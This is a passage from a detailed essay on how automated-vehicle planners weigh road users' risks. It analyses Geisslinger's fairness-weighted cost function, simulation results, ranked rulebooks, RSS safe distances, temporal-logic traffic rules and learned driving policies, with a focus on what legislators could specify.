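Geisslinger demonstrates the planner's cap on acceptable risk with a vehicle that follows a slow scooter while trucks approach in the other lane. The vehicle overtakes when there is no cap but stays behind when the cap is 10⁻⁷. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it could not properly assess the risk of overtaking and might start a manoeuvre it should have rejected.

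*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision Making* (2023) makes a first attempt to derive the figure by comparing automated vehicles with other types of mobility.

Making a cap on each person's risk stricter can leave a cyclist in more danger. In the earlier example, where the vehicle can't wait behind the cyclist, the risks to the cyclist, the occupant and the oncoming driver are 8, 1 and 1 millionths in the close pass (A), and 3, 5 and 3 millionths in the wide pass (B). A cap of 6 millionths per person rules out A, so the planner chooses B. A cap of 4 rules out both, and the planner falls back on its cost function. If that function counts only total risk, the planner chooses A, which totals 10 millionths against 11 for B, and the stricter cap has given the cyclist less room. A regulator who sets a cap must therefore also specify what the planner does when it can't meet it.

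### Four cost terms

The cost function has four terms, written here for n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ and possible harms H₁ to Hₙ.

- Total risk: J_B = (R₁ + … + Rₙ) / n
- Equality: J_E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs / the number of pairs
- The worst-off person: J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, with γ at least 1
- Responsibility: J_R = r₁R₁ + … + rₙRₙ, with each r at least 0 and below 1

The planner combines them as follows:

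J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The cost function's term for the worst-off person does not account for probability. It penalises a trajectory according to the most severe injury that could happen on it, however unlikely. Possible harms are far larger numbers than risks, so the exponent γ reduces the term to a similar size.

The responsibility term is subtracted from the total, so each person's risk is multiplied by (1 − r). An r of 0.6 gives the speeding driver the weight of 0.4 used in the earlier example. The planner works out where each road user could lawfully be in the next few seconds, and assigns responsibility to anyone who would have to leave that area to be in a collision.

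Geisslinger also had to correct for the vehicle's incomplete information about other road users' risks. The vehicle calculates its own risk of colliding with each road user around it, but for each of them it calculates only the risk of colliding with the vehicle. If the planner compared total risks, the vehicle's total would always appear largest, and the equality term would favour its occupants. The planner therefore compares the risks for each possible collision separately.

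### The close pass or the wide pass?

With equality added to the rules compared earlier, two favour each pass. For simplicity, each person here has a single risk.

| Rule | Close pass (A) | Wide pass (B) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 10 | 11 | A |
| Sum of the gaps between pairs | 7 + 7 + 0 = 14 | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 | B |
| Largest individual risk | 8 | 5 | B |
| Occupant's risk only | 1 | 5 | A |

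A regulator could combine two of these rules in one short formula:

cost = total risk + w × largest individual risk

A then has a cost of 10 + 8w and B has a cost of 11 + 5w, so the planner chooses B when w is greater than one third. In doing so, it accepts one more unit of total risk to reduce the most exposed person's risk by three units. Like λ, w sets an exchange rate that people can debate in plain terms.

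With Geisslinger's formula, the choice between A and B can depend on the exponent γ, which looks like a technical detail. Using the dissertation's weights of 0.53 for total risk and 0.12 for equality, those two terms add up to 2.33 millionths for A and 2.10 millionths for B, so B has the lower cost before the worst-off term is added. That term has a weight of 0.35 and depends on harms, which the example doesn't specify. Suppose the worst outcome of the close pass is hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.4, and the worst outcome of the wide pass is a head-on crash, with a harm of 0.6. The term then counts against B, even though the head-on crash is very unlikely. If γ is 25, it adds about 1 millionth to B's cost, so A wins and the cyclist gets 1.0 metre of clearance. If γ is 30, it adds less than 0.1 millionths, so B wins and the cyclist gets 1.8 metres.

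### What 2,000 simulations found

Geisslinger ran several versions of the planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public platform for testing planners. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were handmade to be dangerous. They are hard enough that the winning planners in two phases of a 2023 competition on the platform solved only 36% and 50% of scenarios. The harm is therefore much higher than on real roads, and only the comparison between planners is meaningful. The simulated road users follow fixed paths and never react to the automated vehicle, so Geisslinger could not test the responsibility term and left it out.

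The baseline planner has no risk term, only terms for speed and position in the lane. The selfish planner adds only the risk to the automated vehicle. Three more planners each use a single fairness rule, and the combined planner uses all three with the weights given above. The table gives the sum of H over all the simulated crashes. Geisslinger includes vulnerable road users in the total for third parties, so the column for people in other vehicles is that total minus vulnerable road users.

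| Planner | Automated vehicle | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Combined | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |

Even the selfish planner cut harm to vulnerable road users by more than half compared with the baseline, presumably because most ways of avoiding a crash protect both sides. The combined planner more than halved it again, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of risk from vulnerable road users to the automated vehicle, but more of the risk shifted to other motorists. Harm to people in other vehicles rose by 1.07, about twice the 0.51 increase for the vehicle whose software had changed.

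The planner that minimised only total risk did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the combined planner, and slightly better overall. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore came from counting everybody's risk, and very little from the two fairness terms.

Those terms did badly when used alone. The equality rule gave vulnerable road users the best protection, but compared with the total-risk planner, it added almost nine units of harm to people in vehicles for every unit it spared vulnerable road users. The worst-off rule did worse than the selfish planner, even for vulnerable road users. The likely reason is that it ignores probability, so it gives up large reductions in likely harm to make improbable crashes slightly milder. A law that gives priority to the worst-off person should define that person as the one at greatest risk, not the one with the worst conceivable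 injury.

These totals come from few serious crashes. A person's harm in one crash can't exceed 1, so the difference of 1.91 between the selfish and combined planners could come from as few as two people being hit. In the 2022 version, which weighted all the rules equally, harm to third parties was similar under the ethical and selfish settings.

The cap had a larger effect on total harm than the choice between selfish and combined weights. Adding a cap of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner cut total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, a reduction about ten times the difference between the combined and selfish planners, and left each group's share much the same. Tightening the cap to 10⁻⁶ raised the total to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes this increase to the simulated traffic never reacting, so a car that slows down to be safe may get hit from behind.

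### Who sets the weights?

The combined planner's weights come from an online survey with nine questions, each offering two ways to divide risk between two strangers. In the survey's sample question, option A gives the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the second unhurt. Option B gives the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. Total risk is 0.48 in both options. B divides it more equally, but the worst possible harm is less severe in A, so the choice shows whether the respondent cares more about equal risk or about limiting the worst harm.

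Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted each of 247 people's answers, then averaged them. The three rules fitted the answers of 80.6% of respondents without contradiction, compared with about 7% for random answers. But views varied widely, especially on the worst-off person, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average of them is a compromise rather than a consensus. Four fifths of the respondents were men, and most were German.

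The survey and the planner also treat harm differently. The survey questions used harm without adjustment, which is equivalent to setting γ to 1, whereas the planner raises harm to a power to shrink it. A respondent whose answers implied a weight of 0.35 for the worst-off person was therefore weighing a different quantity from the one the planner multiplies by 0.35.

Some choices of weights are mistakes. Suppose one person has a risk of 8 and another a risk of 1. With equal weights, as in the 2022 tests, the terms for total risk and equality add up to a cost of 4.5 + 7 = 11.5. If the safer person's risk rises to 2 and the worst possible injury stays the same, the cost falls to 5 + 6 = 11. The planner would then choose an outcome that is worse for one person and better for nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. With the survey's weights, the cost rises from 3.23 to 3.37, because levelling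 down lowers the cost only when the weight on equality is more than half the weight on total risk.

Without needing a survey, a legislature could require that raising anyone's risk always raises the cost, all else equal, and leave the weights open to debate within that limit. The weights are easy to change. In TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the Munich researchers' public code, the user selects the ethical, selfish or standard setting with one word when starting the evaluation.

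### What a harm model treats as relevant

The weights apply only after the harm model has estimated how severe each person's injuries would be, and those estimates depend strongly on vehicle mass. Suppose an automated vehicle weighing 1,800 kg must hit either a 1,000 kg car or a 2,500 kg car, with equal probability and a closing speed of 50 km/h in both cases.

| Car hit | Speed change for its occupants | Speed change for the automated vehicle's occupants |
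|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 32 km/h | 18 km/h |
| 2,500 kg | 21 km/h | 29 km/h |

A planner that counts only its own occupants' harm steers towards the small car, while one that counts everyone's harm steers towards the heavy car. At these speeds, injury risk rises more than proportionally with the change in speed, so splitting that change more evenly between the vehicles reduces the total harm. This resembles the problem of the motorcyclist who becomes the preferred target because he wears a helmet. The objection is weaker for the heavy car, because it does more harm to whatever it hits, whereas a helmet endangers nobody.

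A pedestrian's body mass hardly affects how much a collision with a car changes their speed. An 1,800 kg car that hits a pedestrian at 50 km/h changes a 20 kg child's speed by 49.5 km/h and an 80 kg adult's by 47.9 km/h. Estimating pedestrians' body weight would therefore introduce a personal characteristic for almost no gain in accuracy. Age would improve the estimates more, but Geisslinger leaves it out because of the legal bans.

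The model also leaves out how many people a vehicle is carrying, which the sensors usually can't detect. The planner adds up risk over road users, so a full bus counts as one road user, the same as a cyclist. Anyone who wants software to protect the larger group would first have to give it a way to count passengers.

### Errors larger than the difference

No risk model can reliably distinguish totals of 10 and 11, because a small change in the predicted spread can change the risk many times over. Suppose the close pass leaves 1.0 metre of clearance, a collision would cause a harm of 0.25, and the cyclist's sideways position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 cm. The probability of contact is then about 32 in a million, which gives the risk of 8 millionths in the example. If the standard deviation is 30 cm instead, the risk is over 100 millionths, more than 13 times as high.

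Much smaller errors change the decision. If the cyclist's true risk in the close pass is 7 instead of 8, w must exceed 1 before the wide pass is chosen. If it is 9, any positive w is enough. Comparing the largest individual risks is less sensitive to error, because the cyclist's risk in the close pass would have to fall from 8 to below 5 to reverse the result.

The prediction network has known faults. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, also used Wale-Net and found that its predictions were often physically impossible, and were overconfident, especially about the immediate future. They replaced its output with a simpler model's whenever a prediction implied too much acceleration. Geisslinger reports that the network also assigns some probability to places where no vehicle can drive, which makes collisions look less likely than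 they are.

Predicted risk was a poor guide to who got hurt in the 2,000 scenarios. The highest risks the planners calculated for the automated vehicle were lower than those for any other group, yet under most of the planners it suffered more harm than all the other road users combined. It also hit barriers and other fixed objects, which the other road users could not do because they followed fixed paths.

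Repeating the experiment also changed the results considerably. Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, ran the 2022 planner on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios and recorded a total harm of 22.35, compared with 15.21 for the combined planner in the dissertation. The weights and scenarios may have differed, but the gap of about 7 is more than twenty times the difference between Geisslinger's selfish and combined planners. A manufacturer that submits such totals to an authority should have to show that its ranking of planners holds when the scenarios change.

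### Discounting the risk of people at fault

Geisslinger and colleagues added the responsibility discount partly to discourage pedestrians from stepping out in front of automated vehicles and counting on them to stop. Because a large discount could make the planner seek to harm the person at fault, they kept r below 1.

That safeguard fails when the equality term is active. Suppose an innocent person has a risk of 8 and a speeding driver a risk of 1, with r at 0.6. Under the survey's weights, the discounted total-risk term and the equality term add up to 3.07. If the driver's risk rises to 2 and nothing else changes, the sum falls to 3.05. The planner would choose to endanger the driver more even though no one benefits, which the limit on r should have prevented. With these weights, this can happen whenever r exceeds about 0.55 and the person at fault has the lowest risk.

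The discount also treats children unfairly. The planner infers responsibility from where a person is and what the traffic rules allow, so a six-year-old who chases a ball into the road gets the same discount as a reckless adult. The 2022 paper concedes that software can't distinguish a careless pedestrian from someone running for their life. An exemption for children would probably be unlawful, because the planner would have to classify people by age and give some of them more weight, which European law forbids in an emergency where lives are at stake.

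Even for adults, the discount is hard to reconcile with European law, which bans ranking people outside the vehicle below its occupants and makes no exception for fault. If a jaywalker counts 0.4 and a passenger counts 1, the software ranks the jaywalker's protection lower. The law is unclear about ranking two people outside the vehicle, so the discount might be lawful between them.

Geisslinger and colleagues also give every motor vehicle a small r that depends on its mass, because heavy vehicles create more danger in traffic. This protects a cyclist in a conflict with a car, but in a conflict between a small automated car and a lorry, the lorry driver gets the larger discount, so a person outside the automated car counts for less than the people in it. A developer could avoid all these problems by dropping the discount and letting the vehicle follow ordinary rules of priority. This would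 lose no measured benefit, since the simulations left the term out.

### Later planners

Wei and Wang also tried to improve the 2022 planner by adding a cost that applies when a trajectory's total risk exceeds a reference value, and by giving the prediction network an attention module, which helps it pick out the most relevant past positions. The share of scenarios the vehicle completed rose from 70.70% to 77.95%, and total harm fell from 22.35 to 18.16. An authority that looked only at total harm would have approved of the change, even though harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suggest that their new cost term may have too much weight, but the cause is uncertain because they changed two things at once.

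The same fairness terms can shape a controller that learns by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) trained one in a simulator on traffic that Waymo recorded in six US cities. At each step it chooses a sideways position, a speed and a planning time, which a conventional controller carries out. Training rewards good driving but limits a separate cost that combines total risk, equality and the worst-off person. Dangerous moments are rare in the recordings, so the training replays them more often. Li and Okhrin report lower ethical risk than the comparison methods while maintaining driving performance.

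Two details of the design matter more for a cyclist than the fairness terms do. First, the program sets the collision probability to zero unless the vehicle and the other road user would overlap when following their most likely paths. A pass with a metre to spare involves no overlap, so the close pass and the wide pass would both count as no risk to the cyclist, and no fairness term could differentiate between them. Second, the reward has its own weights, which deduct 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. The reward therefore penalises driving onto an empty verge as heavily as hitting a pedestrian, and only the separate risk cost distinguishes the two.

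### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that planners of this kind estimate risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view. A driver being overtaken may not have seen the vehicle in the blind spot and can't predict that it will cut in. From that driver's point of view, the manoeuvre is riskier than the vehicle calculates. Their planner therefore estimates risk twice for each pair of road users, once with the vehicle's uncertainty about the other person's movements and once with that person's presumed uncertainty about the vehicle's.

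The study compared three planners. The egoistic planner minimises risk from the vehicle's perspective, the altruistic planner minimises it from everyone else's, and the collective planner minimises the average of the two. The tests covered 683 CommonRoad scenarios, of which 547 were T-junctions, 71 were merges and 65 came from recordings of a US highway. The altruistic and collective planners were each run with low, moderate and high uncertainty among the other road users.

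Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one reduced the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the vehicle's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. It made almost as much progress, covering at least 51.7 metres on average in the T-junction scenarios against 52.3 for the egoistic planner. The altruistic planner performed worst overall, because it put its own vehicle at considerable risk without consistently making others much safer. The collective planner merged into a narrow gap when others could predict the vehicle well, and otherwise slowed down and waited for a larger one.

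This approach could help with the close pass, since a cyclist often can't see a car coming from behind and may move out around a pothole. A planner that allowed for the cyclist being unaware of the car would probably leave more room. But the planner has to estimate what the cyclist knows, and if it wrongly estimates that the cyclist has seen the car, it will drive more assertively and put the cyclist in danger.

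The evidence so far is also indirect. Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, at the same level for everyone in a scenario, and those road users did not react to the vehicle. They measured success by the risk costs that the planners calculate, not by crashes or injuries. They also did not report cyclists and pedestrians separately, so it is unclear how much of the average reduction for other road users would reach the people with the least protection.

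## Can ranked rules and safe-distance limits replace weights?

A planner can make ethical trade-offs by assigning a weight to each person's risk, and a slight change to a weight can change how the vehicle behaves. Legislators might prefer not to set these weights. Engineers have developed ways to rank the rules a vehicle must follow, fix the distances it must keep, and turn traffic law into formulas that software can check. None of these methods explicitly requires a number for how much one person's safety counts against another's.

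### Rules in order of priority

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy, an Aptiv company. A rule in their sense is a function that measures how badly an outcome breaks a requirement, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, it could be the time spent above the limit. For a collision with a person, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, and it compares outcomes as follows:

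x is at least as good as y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y, there is a higher-priority rule that x breaks less badly than y

When the rules form a single ranked list, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie.

Suppose the car behind the cyclist ranks its rules in this order: keep a safe gap to oncoming traffic, leave the cyclist 1.5 m, minimise delay.

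| Option | Gap to oncoming traffic | 1.5 m from the cyclist | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close pass, 1.0 m | Kept | Broken by 0.5 m | 0 s |
| B: wide pass, 1.8 m | Broken | Kept | 0 s |
| C: wait | Kept | Kept | 8 s |

Option A, the close pass, breaks the clearance rule, and option B breaks the top rule, so the car waits (option C). It would still wait if the delay were eight minutes. A controller that weighed delay against risk would make the close pass if the wait were long enough.

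In the variant where a tailgating lorry rules out waiting, the list selects A, and the cyclist bears most of the risk. If the clearance rule were ranked first, the list would select B. Whoever ranks these two rules therefore chooses between the cyclist's safety and that of the people in the two cars. The ranking is also absolute, so the list selects A even if B's gap in the traffic is only a tenth of a second too short.

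Censi and colleagues tested a ranking of collisions by fault. They gave their planner false data showing that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one driving the wrong way in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) and could brake at only 3.5 m/s², so it could not avoid a collision. When the planner treated all collisions alike, it steered into the opposite lane, because that path left more distance for braking. When avoiding collisions that were the car's own fault took priority over avoiding those that others caused, it kept the car in its lane, where the impact was faster.

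That order could be dangerous for people on foot. If an automated car can avoid a jaywalker in its lane only by scraping an oncoming car, it would be at fault for the scrape but not for the jaywalker's injury, so the planner hits the jaywalker. To prevent this, a rule on harm to people would have to rank above the fault rules. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top of the illustrative order they suggest for a robotaxi.

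### A thousandth at the top of the list

Strict ranking is very sensitive to small differences in the higher-priority rules. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) compares a trajectory with a cost of 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the lower one to a trajectory with costs of 3.006 and 2. Strict ranking selects the first trajectory because its cost on the higher-priority rule is 0.001 lower, even though its cost on the lower-priority rule is fifty times as high.

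They solve this by sorting violations into levels. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 km/h or by 1 km/h might count the same, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would count as worse. The levels also let a planner store the whole ranking in one number. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, in that order. Collisions have levels 0 and 1, progress has 0 to 6, and lane-keeping has 0 to 3. This score preserves the ranking:

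score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane

A trajectory that goes round the obstacle and returns to its lane has levels 0, 1 and 1 and scores 5. One that stays in lane but makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48. The multipliers 32 and 4 are weights, but no gain in progress or lane-keeping can make up for a collision, because those two rules together add at most 27 to the score.

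However, a planner with only two levels for collisions would treat a pedestrian and a parked car alike if it had to hit one of them, and would choose whichever option allowed more progress. A law based on levels would need several levels for harm to people. Halder and colleagues also want a safety operator or an automated check to approve any deliberate rule-breaking in advance. Without approval, the vehicle would perform a fail-safe manoeuvre.

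Another solution is to give each rule a threshold and treat any risk below it as acceptable. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) illustrates this with a car travelling at 54 km/h towards pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The top rule is to avoid hitting them, and the severity of a violation is the square of the impact speed in metres per second. Slowing down makes a collision more likely, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross.

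| Manoeuvre | Chance of hitting someone | Impact speed | Average violation | Worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.1% | 54 km/h | 0.225 | 225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 48 km/h | 1.75 | 175 |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on, but move over 1 m | 0 | None | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently is worse than carrying on if judged by the average, but better if judged by the worst case. One standard risk measure ignores a chosen share of the worst cases. If that share is 0.1%, carrying on gets a risk score of zero and ranks best, because it also breaks no lower rule. Avoiding pedestrians would still be the top rule, but a fleet that carried on in this situation 10,000 times a day would hit about ten people a day. A law that ranks rules must therefore also specify how to measure risk.

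Thresholds still give risk a weight, which is infinite when risk is above the threshold and zero when it is below. If the required clearance from a cyclist is 1.5 m, the ranked list gives the planner no reason to leave 1.8 m when doing so would delay the car by a tenth of a second.

Planning with a strict ranking is also slow, since the planner may have to solve a separate problem for each level of priority, many times a second. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a search that can stop at any time and still show how far its choice could be from the best at each level. The search needs a known limit on how fast risk changes as the manoeuvre changes, which may be hard to establish for near misses.

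Engineers at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, went back to weights to make their planner fast enough. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) sort rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulation, comfort and efficiency. Their planner squares each violation and multiplies it by a weight, and the weights differ by up to 100 million to one. At that ratio, one unit of violation in the lowest tier carries the same penalty as 0.0001 units in the top tier, so a large enough gain in efficiency can still outweigh a small loss of safety. The engineers accept this and describe their planner as biased towards the priorities rather than bound by them.

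In 150 simulated scenarios based on Waymo recordings, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human driving. Its compliance with speed limits was 2.3 points lower. The planner also had no term for 12 of the 25 rules in the full evaluation, including yielding at crosswalks, so the average is weak evidence of how it behaves around pedestrians.

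### A distance that depends on someone else's brakes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires a vehicle to keep calculated distances from others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua designed it at Mobileye as a mathematical version of the duty of care, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They thought test driving could not prove that a vehicle was safe enough, partly because any change to the planning software would mean driving the test miles again. A vehicle that follows RSS should never cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

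*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) lists the rules. The vehicle must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is poor. It must also avoid any collision it can avoid without causing another. In the case of the truck and the elderly pedestrian, the last condition would keep the car off the pavement.

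The safe following distance in RSS is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the automated vehicle, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, and ρ is the automated vehicle's response time. In the worst case, the automated vehicle accelerates at a during that time and then brakes at only b, while the vehicle in front brakes at B. The first three terms add up to the distance the automated vehicle needs to stop, and the last is the distance the vehicle in front covers while stopping.

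Suppose both vehicles are doing 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b = 6 m/s². The automated vehicle then needs 25.7 metres to stop. How much of that distance it must keep clear depends on the assumption about the other driver's brakes.

| Hardest braking assumed in front (B) | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 1.6 m |
| 6 m/s² | 9.6 m |
| 8 m/s² | 13.6 m |
| 10 m/s² | 16.0 m |
| Stops dead | 25.7 m |

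*ScenePilot* (2026) describes RSS distances as intentionally conservative, but they can be as short as 1.6 metres at 50 km/h, which is tailgating. If the law assumed that the car in front would brake at no more than 6 m/s², and it braked at 8 m/s², the automated vehicle could hit it at about 25 km/h while complying fully. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that RSS prevents collisions between vehicles travelling one behind the other, but the proof holds only while everyone brakes within the assumed limits.

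Longer distances make trips slower and make it easier for other drivers to cut in, so choosing B involves much the same trade-off as choosing λ. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted to settle such values with regulators. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake, but does not set their values, so a manufacturer could follow it and still choose a short distance. A rear-end crash would hurt a motorcyclist most, so a regulator that fixed the values could require a higher B behind motorcycles, which would give riders more room without assigning a weight to their lives.

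Fixed values cause problems when conditions change. On a wet road where the automated vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², it would need a following distance of 22.8 metres instead of 13.6 if the vehicle in front could still brake at 8 m/s². *VLM-CASE* (2026) reports that values fixed at design time end up either unsafe or too cautious. *SafeCast* (2025) instead infers braking limits and similar values from the past movements of surrounding traffic, which could be risky if a driver who has braked gently all day suddenly brakes hard. A legal minimum for B would limit that risk, and software could still lengthen the distance in rain.

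RSS has a sideways version of the formula for passing a cyclist. This simplified example assumes that the car and the cyclist may each accelerate towards the other at 1 m/s² for their response time and then correct at the same rate. If both response times are 0.5 seconds, each moves 0.25 m towards the other, and the pass at 1.0 m is allowed. If the cyclist's response time is a full second, she moves 1.0 m, which brings the total to 1.25 m, and the same pass is forbidden. Her assumed response time therefore plays the same role as her weight did in the cost function.

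Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) assigns blame and does not minimise harm. Suppose an automated car has to brake for traffic ahead while a motorcyclist follows too closely. The car brakes more gently than RSS prescribes to give the rider time, and bumps the car in front at walking pace. Under RSS, the automated car would be responsible, even if braking gently had saved the rider's life. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticises RSS for results like this, where departing from the prescribed response helps other people.

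A distance rule also can't rank options that all break it. If a van cuts in and leaves no safe path, the formula shows that every distance is too short, but not whether to risk hitting the van or the cyclist beside it. Censi and colleagues avoid this problem by never treating a situation as infeasible, so a rulebook always ranks the remaining options, however bad.

### Traffic law as a formula

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what must hold over time, using operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The clearance rule for cyclists becomes

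always (passing a cyclist → clearance ≥ 1.5 m)

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) translates rules for dual carriageways into linear temporal logic, which evaluates each rule only as true or false. Signal temporal logic also measures the margin by which a rule is met or broken. For this rule, the margin is the smallest clearance during the pass minus 1.5 m, so A gets −0.5 m and B gets +0.3 m. A planner can use the margin to choose between two violations. But a brief dip to 1.0 m gets the same margin as a kilometre spent that close to the cyclist, so Halder and colleagues add a measure of how long the violation lasts.

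Translating traffic rules into formal logic takes a lot of work. According to *TR2MTL* (2024), researchers had formalised selected rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and the German road traffic code by hand, including those on intersections, safe distance and overtaking. *TR2MTL* uses a large language model for this. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes running translated rules together to find conflicts between them. A legislature could do this before it passes the rules.

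The way a rule is formalised can change which trajectory is preferred. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalised 19 driving rules and compared the resulting rankings with human preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenarios. One variant required only the centre of the car, instead of the whole car, to be on the correct side of the road. This changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and the deciding rule in 171.

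Chang and colleagues' original rulebook agreed with people 80.9% of the time. This is close to the best anyone could expect, since individual annotators agreed with the combined human verdict only about 84% of the time. When pedestrians walked close to the car, people mostly wanted it to hold its course, but the rulebook ranked swerving higher because it gave more clearance. Chang and colleagues had to leave out the rules on progress and comfort because the dataset did not support them, so the agreement rate does not measure how much delay people would accept to make a cyclist safer.

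### What a legislator could write

| Method | A possible clause | Figures the law must supply | Left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked rules | The vehicle shall not exceed the risk threshold for any person in order to save time | A threshold for each rule and a way to measure risk | Every choice below the thresholds |
| Safe distance | The vehicle shall be able to stop without a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² | Response times and braking for each kind of road user | Every choice that keeps the distance |
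| Temporal logic | The vehicle shall leave a cyclist at least 1.5 m throughout a pass | Distances, times and exceptions | What to do when rules conflict |

The clause on passing a cyclist is the easiest to enforce, because an examiner can measure the gap from outside the vehicle. The safe-distance clause also requires assumptions about braking, but the European Commission's cut-in formula already contains assumptions of this kind. Ranking is most useful as a supplement to both clauses, to determine which duty takes priority when the vehicle can't meet them all.

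A legislature would not have to rank every rule. Censi and colleagues' production rulebooks had about 15 rules, and they estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They want national or global regulation to set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate, and would leave many of the rest to manufacturers. Their mathematics supports this division, because they proved that a developer who adds priorities between unranked rules, or adds new rules at the bottom, never reverses a preference the original rulebook had settled.

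Under the same proof, developers can merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum with any positive weights. Suppose lawmakers gave the occupant's risk and the cyclist's risk the same top rank, intending them to be treated equally. A manufacturer could count the occupant's risk fifteen times as heavily as the cyclist's and still comply with the rulebook. To prevent that, the law would have to specify how to combine the two risks, for example by adding them with equal weights or by taking the larger one.

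Routine driving is harder to cover with any of these clauses. The car between a truck and a small car can satisfy every distance rule in many positions. If both drivers' risks are below the threshold, its position under a ranked list depends on lower priorities, comfort or delay. To set how far the car may move towards the small car, regulators would need a rule for weighing the two drivers' remaining risks.

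## What can a rule bind when driving is learned from data?

Ranked rules and distance limits are designed for planners whose behaviour an engineer writes down. For a learned driving system, engineers instead choose examples and a scoring method, and training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its driving scores well. The trained network is a policy, a function that turns what the vehicle observes into what it does next. It contains no list of priorities that a law could amend. People still decide whose safety the policy protects, but they do so earlier, when they choose the examples and the scoring method.

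### How a network learns to drive

The simplest way to learn driving from data is to imitate human drivers. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model from the chip maker NVIDIA that takes video from two front cameras and produces a written explanation and a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA's data comprise 80,000 hours of driving in 25 countries. Training first makes the network more likely to do what the human driver did. If those drivers usually passed cyclists with a metre to spare, the network learns to do the same, and so makes the same trade-off between a cyclist's risk and the driver's time. Human annotators label part of the data and discard clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, so somebody has to decide whether a one-metre pass counts as unsafe.

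The second method is reinforcement learning. The network tries out driving, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. A reward is an objective function, but it operates during training and not while the vehicle drives. The part of NVIDIA's reward that concerns the path has three terms, written here as a cost:

cost = λ₁ × (distance from the human's path)² + λ₂ × (1 if the path leads to a collision, otherwise 0) + λ₃ × jerk

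NVIDIA's formula combines three terms, for distance from the recorded driver's path, collisions, and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), but gives no values for their weights. Suppose the recorded driver passed a cyclist at 1.0 m and the network proposes an equally smooth pass at 1.8 m. Neither path hits anyone, so the collision term is zero for both, but the first term penalises the wider pass for being 0.8 m from the driver's path. The closer pass therefore scores better whatever the weights. The collision term also has the same value for a cyclist as for a van, at any speed. Even so, adding the safety reward cut the rate of close encounters with other road users from 6.2% to 3.7%.

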